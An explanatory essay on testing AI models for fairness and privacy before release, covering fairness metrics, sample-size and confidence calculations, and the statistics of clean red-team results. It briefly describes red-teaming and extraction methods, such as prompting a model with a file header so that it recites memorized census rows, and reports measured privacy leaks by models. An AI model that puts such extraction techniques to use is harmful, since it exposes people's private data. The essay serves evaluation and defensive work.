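# Testing AI models for privacy and fairness before release: what validation can and cannot catch

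## What is tested before release, and against which criteria

Validation means testing a trained AI model against stated criteria to decide whether it is fit for a particular use. The developer usually does this before release, and a buyer such as a bank or a hospital may do it again before using the model. Most validation measures how often the model gets the right answer. That measure doesn't show whether the model treats groups of people differently (fairness) or whether it reveals or works out private facts about individuals (privacy), so some validation tests for these separately.

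Developers train a model by fitting its adjustable numbers to a set of examples, called training data. A score on those same examples would overstate how well the model handles new ones, so developers hold back a test set, a finite collection of cases not used in training. The EU's AI Act similarly describes testing data as data used for an "independent evaluation" of a system before it goes on the market (European Commission, *Article 3*). The Act's term "validation data" can mislead, because it means the data developers use to tune a model while they are still building it. Release is when the developer first makes the model available to others.

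Banks have tested models under supervision for longer than most industries, and their regulators distinguish between validation, monitoring and internal audit. In the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other US regulators, validation evaluates whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie, generally before first use. Monitoring means continuing to measure the model once it is in use, because clients, products and markets change. The guidance lists monitoring as one component of validation in a broad sense, but a decision to release a model can rest only on evidence gathered beforehand. Internal audit checks whether the bank's overall management of models, including validation, is rigorous, and generally does not repeat the tests.

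In an outside audit, someone independent of the developer examines the model or the developer's tests of it. Outside auditors often have less information than the developer. Federal Reserve guidance notes that even a bank that has bought a model may not receive the code or data behind it. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative AI as too new and fast-changing. It also states that "material model risk can remain" after rigorous validation.

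For general-purpose models, the public mostly relies on what developers choose to publish, often in a system card, the developer's report on its pre-release tests. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 release-time reports from developers and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They found that developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and that their reporting on bias was declining. Outside evaluators covered bias more broadly and rigorously. Only developers can report authoritatively on where the training data came from, but interviews with them suggested that they give such disclosures low priority unless these help adoption or satisfy a rule. Because developers can run tests without publishing them, these counts measure disclosure and give only a rough indication of how much testing takes place.

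### A screening tool and two groups

Suppose an employer buys a tool that predicts which job applicants would quit within a year. The employer rejects everyone the tool flags and interviews everyone else. The vendor tests the tool on 2,000 past employees, 1,000 from each of two groups, by comparing its flags with who quit within a year. The vendor has to use past employees because nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed.

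| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and quit (true positives) | 120 | 240 |
| Flagged, but stayed (false positives) | 80 | 160 |
| Not flagged, and stayed (true negatives) | 720 | 540 |
| Not flagged, but quit (false negatives) | 80 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means that the tool flagged the applicant, which counts against them. The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true. It is 20% in group A (200 quit) and 30% in group B (300 quit).

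The selection rate is the share of a group that gets an interview, here 80% for group A and 60% for group B. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so group B's is 60/80, or 0.75. These two measures protect a group as a whole against exclusion, whatever the reason.

The false positive rate is the share of people who stayed that the tool wrongly flagged as likely to leave. It was 10% in group A (80 of 800) and 23% in group B (160 of 700). This measure is meant to protect applicants who would have stayed but lose an interview because of the tool's mistake.

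The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong. In group A, 80 of 200 flags were wrong, and in group B, 160 of 400, so the rate is 40% in both. It protects people who are flagged, because the employer can use it to judge how far to trust a flag.

The tool is calibrated if, in both groups, each risk score matches the share of applicants with that score who quit. For example, if it gives every flagged applicant a 60% risk and everyone else a 10% risk, it is perfectly calibrated when 60% of the flagged applicants and 10% of the others quit in each group. Calibration protects applicants against scores that overstate their group's risk, and it protects the employer who relies on the scores.

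Whether the tool is fair depends on the criterion. The vendor can correctly say that it is calibrated and has equal false discovery rates across groups. An applicant from group B can also correctly say that, among applicants who would have stayed, those in her group were more than twice as likely to be wrongly rejected as those in group A. More data would not settle the disagreement, because the two are applying different criteria, and when base rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot in general equalize all of these measures.

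Average accuracy would not have revealed that the tool's fairness was open to dispute, because it counts all errors equally, regardless of their type or whom they affect. The tool is right about 1,620 of the 2,000 people, or 81%. Suppose a second tool gives the same results for group A but flags only 200 people in group B, 140 of them correctly. In group B, it makes 60 false positives and 160 false negatives, whereas the first tool made 160 false positives and 60 false negatives. The total is 220 errors in both cases, so overall accuracy is still 81%. Yet group B's selection rate rises to 80%, the impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 1, and the false positive rate in group B falls from 23% to 9%. Calibration also no longer holds.

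### The four-fifths guideline

The best-known threshold for the impact ratio comes from 1978 guidelines on employee selection. Under the text published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency for job discrimination (EEOC (2024)), federal enforcers generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The invented tool, at 0.75, falls below that threshold. But a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), a technical assistance document, addresses adverse impact in AI hiring tools.

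On December 8, 2026, the commission voted 2–1 to rescind the selection guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) also reports the approval of a final rule. As the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explained when the plan appeared in July, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still lets workers sue over a selection procedure that disadvantages one group more than others, and the employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and a business necessity. The commission's plan also left other agencies free to keep applying the guidelines. Employers can therefore still be held liable, but they lose an official method for defending their procedures. The 0.8 figure may well survive as a convention,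 but a developer who uses it now has more reason to explain why.

### Three kinds of privacy harm

Developers often adapt language models to medicine by training them further on patient records, and such a model can repeat parts of those records after deployment, as *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) points out. For example, a hospital clerk might type the opening words of a letter, and a writing assistant might complete it with a real patient's diagnosis. The cause is memorization, which means that the model has stored specific training examples that someone can recover from it.

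Through membership inference, someone can also use a model to establish that a person's record was in its training data, even if the model repeats none of that record. If a clinic trains a model only on its HIV patients, anyone who can establish that a neighbor's record was in the training data learns the neighbor's diagnosis.

The third harm does not require a leak from the training data. A model can deduce a private fact that nobody gave it (attribute inference), or help someone identify the person behind supposedly anonymous data (re-identification). Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, describe models that work out a precise location from a seemingly anonymous photograph. They also describe a related case that depends more on search than deduction. ChatGPT's deep research feature, which gathers material from across the web, found the name of a person's pet cat in a comment in a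 web page's code. Such a detail is sensitive because many websites use a pet's name as a password-recovery question.

Most privacy research addresses only some of these harms. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They classed 92% as work on memorized training data or on cryptographic protection of users' chats, and less than 8% as work on inference, web aggregation and leaks through AI agents combined. The imbalance is probably partly because some harms are easier to define than others. The best-developed safeguard, differential privacy, sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the output of training. It applies to the first two harms but does not prevent a model from inferring personal information from someone's holiday photo.

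Accuracy does not measure any of these three harms. The first two fall on people whose data was used in training, while testers compute accuracy on people who were kept out of the training data. High accuracy also doesn't imply that the model memorized little. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey, cites work suggesting that some memorization may be necessary for accurate learning on some natural kinds of problem. With the third harm, inference, the correct answer is itself the harm. An accuracy test would record a success when a model correctly names the street in a stranger's photograph.

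### Known uses, unknown uses, and the product around the model

The hiring tool was easy to put in a table because its use was known. It makes one prediction, an employer acts on it in one way, and the outcome is known after a year. The same is true of most predictive systems that score people for loans or medical care, though the outcome can take longer to learn or be hard to measure. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no such table because the same model may both draft cover letters and rank job applicants, and its developer may not know about either use.

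Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, conclude that nobody can sensibly prescribe a fair outcome for a model, such as an impact ratio of 0.8, without knowing the context in which it will be used. They propose that model suppliers study how their design choices affect fairness and disclose whom they supply, and that the companies building applications run the tests that depend on context. This seems right, but it leaves the supplier without a pass mark at release. Like Reuel and colleagues, they still see some use in testing the model on its own for skewed associations, as a rough warning to the companies that build on it.

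A model is also only one component of a product. The International Actuarial Association's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) defines the system as the whole machine-based arrangement that turns inputs into outputs, and the model as the core part that makes the inferences. Harm can come from the model or from the rest of the system. Raman and colleagues note that speech recognition makes more errors for speakers of African American Vernacular English, which is a fault in the model. The harm depends on how the model is used, since errors that are a nuisance in a voice memo can become part of the official record in a courtroom transcript. The rest of the system was at fault when more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok became exposed through public links, an incident that Mireshghallah and Li list among recent failures. Testing the model would not have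 revealed those links because they were outside it.

### What a release decision needs

A test result supports a decision to release only if someone has defined what counts as failing. The International Actuarial Association puts objectives and pass criteria before any testing. If the criteria were chosen afterwards, the vendor of the hiring tool could pick the false discovery rate from the finished table and announce perfect equality.

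The release decision needs a criterion, such as the impact ratio, and a threshold, such as 0.8. It also needs a defined population, because a ratio measured among past employees in one city may not hold for other people. Groups within that population matter too. *Statement 23*, part of an Australian government standard for public agencies, requires agencies to check performance across intersecting characteristics, because a problem for older women, for example, might not show up in the results for all women or all older people.

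The criterion also needs a stated level of confidence, because another sample of people would have given somewhat different numbers. For the invented tool, a standard 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.71 to just under 0.80. The method used to calculate such an interval captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The tool fails narrowly, because the whole interval is below 0.80. If the vendor had tested 100 people per group and found the same selection rates, the interval would have run from about 0.62 to 0.90, and the test would have been inconclusive.

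These test results hold only for people like those in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was tested on and the cases it is used on. For example, models that detect melanoma, a skin cancer, are more accurate on lighter skin, which Raman and colleagues trace to the large share of light-skinned patients in the training data. If a developer tests such a model on a similar mix of patients, its average accuracy will look high. In a clinic where most patients have dark skin, the same model will miss more cancers or raise more false alarms.

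## What a test with no failures proves about rare harms

The hiring tool made mistakes often enough for its vendor to count them, but other harms are much rarer. A chatbot might give out a real person's phone number once in 50,000 conversations, and a test of 1,000 conversations would very probably miss it. The tester would then report zero failures, and whoever decides on release would need to know how high the true failure rate could still be.

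### The rule of three

Let p be the true failure rate, and suppose that the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the result of another. Each trial passes with probability 1 − p, and all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a clean result is very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the solution of:

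(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.57%, or one in 174, after 520 clean trials and 0.1% after 3,000.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand introduced doctors to this "rule of three" in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The rule's origin is unknown, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from surgical damage to a major blood vessel. The largest series could not rule out a risk as high as 4 in 1,000, and the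 smallest could not rule out 12 in 100. The smallest series had the highest limit because it had the fewest patients, so its operations were not necessarily the most dangerous.

The limits look less comforting once a product has many users. The table multiplies each limit by ten million uses.

| Trials, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Harms still possible in ten million uses |
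|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | about 57,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | about 300 |

To bring the last column down to one, the tester would need about 30 million clean trials, three times the number of uses. Ten million uses is not many for a popular chatbot. People send language models billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). At a harm rate of one in a million, a billion queries would produce a thousand harmful answers on average.

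The last column gives the worst case that a clean result cannot exclude, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that upper limits chosen out of caution can backfire when used in further calculations. For example, *The First Positive* (2022) describes a medical test that had given no false positives in 13,000 cases, for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. A positive result is always right if the test never gives false positives, but right only 1.7% of the time if the false positive rate is at the upper limit of 3 in 13,000. A doctor who assumed the upper limit to be careful would dismiss nearly every real case. *The Role of Informative Priors* recommends using whatever else is known. For a chatbot, that might include the leak rates of earlier versions. A later section covers the further methods needed to forecast from small tests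 to large deployments.

The rule also applies to each group of users separately, which matters for fairness. If 150 of 3,000 clean test conversations were in Spanish, the upper limit for Spanish speakers is 2%, twenty times the limit for users as a whole. (Comparing failure rates between groups takes a different calculation, which comes in the next section.)

### When a clean result is strong evidence

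*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two hypotheses to measure how far a clean result should change anyone's mind, which an upper limit does not measure. The model is either risky, producing harmful output at some rate p, or acceptable, producing it at half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result if the model is risky, divided by the probability of a clean result if it is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the model is acceptable.

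AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the risky rate is 0.1%, a risky model has a 59% chance of passing all 520 and an acceptable one has a 77% chance, a ratio of 0.77. If the two hypotheses seemed equally likely before the test, a clean result lowers the chance that the model is risky only from 50% to about 44%. If the risky rate is 1%, the chances of passing are 0.5% and 7%, the ratio is 0.07, and the chance that the model is risky falls from 50% to about 7%. The same clean result is much stronger evidence about a common harm than about a rare one, because a risky model is unlikely to avoid a common failure 520 times.

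Kaur then calculates how many prompts are needed to meet a given standard of evidence. Two of the standards in the table below use the odds, which are the probability that the model is risky divided by the probability that it is acceptable. The standard in the middle row is only that a model with the stated harm rate should have less than a 5% chance of passing, which is the rule of three rearranged to give the number of prompts.

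| Standard that a clean result must meet | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is risky | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Less than a 5% chance that a model this harmful passes | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |

AdvBench is large enough to meet all three standards at a harm rate of 1%, but none of them at 0.1%. How strict to be depends on the consequences of a mistake. If releasing a risky model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Kaur calculates that a clean result must cut the odds that the model is risky to a hundredth. That takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

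Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials. Under that limit, a clean result cannot even halve the odds if the harm's rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 (ln 2, or 0.69, divided by half of 100,000). For harms this rare, Kaur wants developers to stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. The limit is an assumption, and a developer who could run a million trials would lower the boundary tenfold. I would still take the general point seriously, because a harm with a rate of 1.4 in 100,000 would happen about 140 times in ten million uses.

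A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result only when the harm is rare. With 520 prompts, Kaur finds that the two are equally strong when the risky rate is about one in 750. At a risky rate of one in 10,000, a clean result lowers the odds that the model is risky by less than 3%, whereas one failure nearly doubles them. At one in 500, the clean result is stronger evidence because it lowers the odds by about 40%, while one failure raises them by only about 20%.

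Kaur also reports that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. Both results suggest that the model is acceptable, because a risky model would have failed about five times in 520 prompts.

### A random check for recoverable records

Suppose a hospital trains a model on a million patient records, and an attacker could recover 40 of them from it. Before release, a tester picks 1,000 records at random and tries to extract each one. The probability of finding at least one of the 40 is 1 − (1 − 0.00004)^1,000, or about 4%. The model passes the other 96% of the time. After a pass, the tester can conclude only that the share of recoverable records is probably below 0.3%, which allows for as many as 3,000 patients. The tester would have to check about 75,000 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 40.

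*VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes a much larger check of this kind at Google. The team gave a language model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of about a million samples from its training text, and compared what it wrote next with the following 50 tokens of each sample. They detected no memorization, exact or approximate. If the samples were a simple random draw, the upper limit on the share of passages memorized would be three in a million. But the training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so even this result would be compatible with about 390,000 recoverable passages.

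The team had evidence beyond the test because it had trained the model with differential privacy, which limits the influence of every 1,024-token sequence in the training data, including those nobody tested. The guarantee is weaker for repeated text, since it treats each copy as a separate sequence, and a document could appear up to seven times. Still, it is a good example of evidence that applies even to harms too rare to sample.

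### Near-duplicates and what counts as one trial

All these calculations assume independent trials, but test sets often violate this assumption. Testers tend to write a few dozen prompts and produce the rest by rewording them. If a model handles one version safely, it will probably handle the others safely, so the reworded versions add little information.

*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an extreme case, a test set for software meant to sort patients' messages by urgency. The messages are in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda. All 17,942 were generated from nine sentences by changing details such as the greeting and the time when symptoms began. If a model made no errors on the set, the rule of three applied to the messages would give an upper limit of 0.02% on its error rate. The exact formula, applied to nine independent sentences, gives 28%. Bayizere's evaluation software counts distinct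 sentences and does not issue a verdict on this set.

Most cases are less extreme, and statisticians correct for them with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the average number of prompts in a family of similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. (Kaur treats this as a first approximation and recommends a model of the correlation itself for the final figure.)

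The correction is just as large in real tests. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage made the standard error, which measures how much a score would vary between samples of questions, about three times as large. The test was therefore only about as informative as one with 1,000 independent questions. Even the usual corrections can fail when a test is small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that, in simulations with grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modeled the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

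A tester also has to decide what counts as one trial. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when sampled once per request, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. A tester who saw only the first figure would think most of the requests could not draw a harmful answer.

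The same ambiguity affects privacy tests. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested whether Gemini, acting as an agent that remembers facts about its user, would disclose those facts in emails to other people. Gemini leaked 71% of the private attributes at least once, including health information and a home address, while its overall leakage rate was 31.9%. Someone worried about a particular secret would look at the 71% figure, and someone estimating how often leaks happen would use the 31.9% rate.

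### Missed failures and unrepresentative cases

A result of zero failures is only as reliable as the method used to detect them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, suggests that when a trial reports no adverse events, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Suppose an automatic judge catches only half of all harmful outputs and flags none in 3,000 trials. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of harms the judge would catch, and so 0.2% on the rate of all harms. This correction is impossible if nobody has measured how many harmful outputs the judge misses.

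A test with no failures is evidence only about the kinds of output it checked. In Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemini 2.5* (2025), testers looked for personal information in outputs they had classed as memorized and found none. Both reports sensibly describe the rate as below their detection thresholds rather than zero. For Gemini 2.5, the detector used broad rules that probably flag too much, which makes the result more convincing. However, the testers applied it only to outputs that matched the training text exactly or nearly so, so they would have missed someone's diagnosis if the model had revealed it in its own words.

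Finally, the test cases have to resemble real use. A clean result on one mix of prompts places no limit on the harm rate for a different mix, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark of harmful requests with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real questions. This may not matter much if the worry is deliberate misuse, because the benchmarks could still be close to what attackers type. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle whether they are.

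### Targeted search

The tests described so far use sampling, which is the right way to estimate how often a failure happens. To find out whether it can happen at all, it is usually better to test where it is most likely.

*CoRTeC* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model, had memorized the Adult dataset, a public file of census records that machine learning students often practice on. The model completed 0 of 25 randomly chosen rows. But when the testers gave it the file's header and the first characters of row 1, it reproduced rows 2 to 25 word for word. The opening of the file appears in many tutorials, so it was the obvious place to look. The file has more than 30,000 rows, and a random sample of 25 would very probably have missed those 24.

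A tester who hand-picks attempts no longer learns the rate of harm, because the success rate depends on how well the tester picked them. The recitation proves that the model stored part of the file, but it doesn't show what share of the file is recoverable or how often an ordinary user would come across it.

A targeted search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Kaur argues that how much this result should count depends on how often the same search would succeed against a risky model and how often it would succeed against an acceptable one. If those rates are 90% and 10%, a single failed search cuts the odds that the model is risky to a ninth. Getting the same reduction from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the rates are 90% and 85%, a failed search cuts the odds by only a third. Testers can measure the first rate by trying the search on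 a model that they know has the flaw, but Kaur finds that developers almost never report it. When an expert sends a hundred prompts, each building on the last, they count as only one trial.

A tester with enough access to the model can recover some of the missing information about rates. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying these along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) steer a search towards harmful answers to one prompt and add up the probabilities that the original model gives to the ones they find. Any harmful answers the search missed would only raise the total, so the total is a proven minimum for the harm rate on that prompt, whereas random sampling with no failures gives a minimum of zero.

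Angell and colleagues directly estimate the rate of harmful answers by altering the model's internal activity to make such answers common. They sample from the altered model and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors often lack. It also gives a rate for only one wording of one request, and the researchers found that even innocent rewording could change that rate by several orders of magnitude.

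## How many people a fairness test needs, and which criteria conflict

The rule of three puts an upper limit on one failure rate, but a fairness test compares two rates, and chance affects both. Suppose the hiring tool's actual false positive rate is 10% in one group and 15% in another. If the vendor tests only a few dozen people from each, the difference may not show up, or the first group may appear to have the higher rate.

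The vendor can calculate beforehand how many people the test needs, once it has chosen a significance level and a statistical power. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when the groups' true rates are equal, and testers usually set it at 5%. Power is the chance that the test detects a difference of a given size if it exists, and testers usually aim for 80%.

### The sample-size formula

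Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula that works for the common fairness measures. With n people in each group and true rates r₁ and r₂, it becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Each r(1 − r) is the variance of a single yes-or-no result, a measure of how noisy the results are. For rates of 10% and 15%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 people per group. Smaller gaps take many more people to detect because the formula divides by the square of the gap, so telling 10% from 12% takes about 3,800 people per group.

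All 680 must be people without the predicted outcome (here, people who would have stayed), because the false positive rate is calculated only from those people. Suppose the smaller group makes up 2% of applicants and 80% of its members would stay. Only 1.6% of a random sample would then be members of that group who would stay, so the vendor needs about 42,500 applicants to find 680 of them. A sample that large would measure the bigger group's rate almost exactly, so if the smaller group has the 15% rate, the vendor needs only about 400 such people from it, which still takes about 25,000 applicants.

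Sampling each group separately, as Singh and colleagues assume, takes far fewer people. If 80% of each group would stay, 850 people from each are enough, or 1,700 in total. But the vendor has to know which group people belong to before choosing them.

### Intersecting groups

Tests on one attribute at a time can miss severe unfairness. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population split evenly by race and sex, and a model that accepts only black men and white women. The model accepts half of each racial group and half of each sex, so separate tests by race and by sex would show no disparity, even though it rejects every black woman and every white man.

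Testers can look at combinations of attributes instead, but the groups shrink quickly. If a test set of 10,000 people records two sexes, five ethnic groups, three age bands and whether someone is disabled, there are 60 combinations, with an average of 167 people in each. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 combinations for a plausible European audit, before including age. The same test set would then have an average of about four people in each combination.

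The minimum detectable disparity is the smallest gap that a test of a given size would detect with the chosen power. The table shows it for two groups of equal size, one with a false positive rate of 10%. (The figure for 50 people is rough, because the formula is less reliable for small groups.)

| People per group for whom the outcome is not true | Lowest rate in the other group that the test would detect | Gap |
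|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32% | 22 points |
| 200 | 20% | 10 points |
| 680 | 15% | 5 points |
| 5,000 | 11.7% | 1.7 points |

With 50 people per group, a test would detect a doubling of the rate, from 10% to 20%, only about three times in ten. As Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN*, an audit that finds no significant difference looks the same whether there is no disparity or the group was too small to reveal one. On synthetic patient records, they found that the number of significant results for an attribute correlated more strongly with the gap relative to the smallest gap the test could detect (rank correlation 0.78) than with the raw gap (0.56).

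Real audits can rest on very few cases. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), one comparison between racial groups used 43 hospital readmissions from 38 patients in one group and 31 from 24 patients in the other. The study also ran the same models under different numerical settings, which can slightly change a model's outputs. This changed 6 of the 17 pass-fail verdicts whose confidence interval contained the pass mark, and none of the other 43 verdicts.

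### Adapting the test to the group's size

Many auditors flag any group whose selection rate differs by more than a fixed amount, such as 10 percentage points, regardless of the group's size. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) instead test whether chance could explain the gap. They count the people selected and rejected in the group and in the rest of the population. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a standard large-sample test, which divides the gap by its standard error. Otherwise they use a Bayesian test, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates, updates it with the counts, and draws many plausible values of the gap. They flag the group if the middle 95% of those values excludes zero.

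They compared the fixed threshold with the adaptive test on records from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, splitting the data at random 20 times and training a new model each time. For one small group, the fixed threshold flagged unfairness in roughly half of the splits, while the adaptive test gave the same result in all 20. In census data, the fixed threshold also missed a gap in a large group that was too consistent to be due to chance.

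The method also shows when a group is too small for the test to flag it, whatever the result. If a tool rejects 30% of people overall, the test flags a group of ten only if at least six are rejected. If the tool rejects 90% overall, the test can flag only groups of at least 35, and in a group of 35 everyone must be rejected. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the range below such limits a "no-power zone". *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) places the limit where the uncertainty in a measured gap exceeds the gap itself. For groups that small, it seems much better to report the result as unresolved, along with the minimum detectable gap, than as a pass.

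Very large groups have the opposite problem, because a test can detect gaps too small to matter. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) therefore test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance. They use a strict test to certify a violation, where a false accusation is the more serious mistake, and a more sensitive one for early screening, where a missed violation may be more serious. A tolerance also raises the number of people needed. If the vendor tolerates 2 points and the true gap is 5, the formula divides by the square of 3 points instead of 5, which raises the number needed per group from 680 to about 1,900.

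Someone also has to decide how to treat a tool when its test results are inconclusive. Suppose the standard is 80% accuracy in every group, and the tool gets 85% in a group of 50. The 90% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 93%. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an "optimist", who presumes that a model is fair until the whole interval falls below the standard, and a "pessimist", who presumes that it is unfair until the whole interval lies above. The optimist would pass this tool, but the pessimist would fail it unless the group had about 140 people, assuming the same accuracy. Himmelreich and colleagues concede that the optimist's rule gives developers a reason not to collect more data. The pessimist's rule seems safer for a tool that can deprive people of a job, but few tools could pass it for the rarest combinations of characteristics.

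### False alarms when testing many groups

If a vendor tests a fair tool on 60 groups at the 5% level, about three groups will appear to face discrimination. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95%. False alarms can hurt the vendor's reputation, and *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* warns that they can also lead developers to make the model less accurate by trying to fix gaps that are only noise.

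The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 60 groups, each test uses a level of about 0.08%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. But the number of people needed per group rises from 680 to about 1,520.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it allows some false alarms and limits only their average share of all flags. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out the steps. The tester first calculates a p-value for each group, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal. The tester then sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit equal to its rank times 5% divided by m. The tester finds the last p-value that is no greater than its limit, and flags that group and every group before it. Suppose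 five groups have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.025, 0.2 and 0.6. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags the first three groups, while Bonferroni would flag only the first.

Overlapping groups complicate testing, since a black woman counts in the results for women, for black people and for black women. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) estimate the noise in every group together by repeatedly resampling the test data. They prove that, with enough data, this procedure limits wrong flags for yes-or-no outcomes however the groups overlap.

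### Weighting violations by group size

To handle small groups, Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap from the overall rate by the group's share of the population, and require the result not to exceed a limit. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up 20% of the population may differ by up to 5 percentage points, and a group that makes up 2% by up to 50. A group that makes up 1% or less may differ by any amount. They argue that some such allowance is necessary because nobody can estimate rates well in tiny groups.

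Himmelreich and colleagues object that this protects small groups least, and that these are often the groups fairness rules exist to protect. It may also discourage data collection. Suppose a group's rate is 30 percentage points from the overall rate. If the group makes up 2% of the data, its score is 0.006 and the model passes. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 5%, the score becomes 0.015 and the same model fails.

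The objection seems right to me, because a group's share is a poor guide to how uncertain its rate is. One percent of ten million users is 100,000 people, enough to measure a gap precisely, but the weighting would still ignore that gap. Ferrara and colleagues also found that no single cutoff on the weighted score separated the groups with statistically clear gaps from the rest. The score is still useful for deciding which problem to fix first, because it reflects how many people a gap affects.

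### Missing and self-reported demographic data

All these tests require knowing who belongs to which group. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), an interview study, found that fairness practitioners' most common concern about self-reported data was that it is often unreliable or incomplete. People often have little incentive to answer, and forms usually make them choose one category from a fixed list.

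Missing answers shrink the usable sample, so if 40% of applicants decline to state their group, the random sample of 42,500 has to grow to about 71,000, even if the people who decline are typical. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) reports on a system for deciding whether to approve medical treatment in advance. When the evaluators left out records with unknown demographics, the comparisons by race became less conclusive, while the gaps by sex, age and socioeconomic status stayed within the tolerance.

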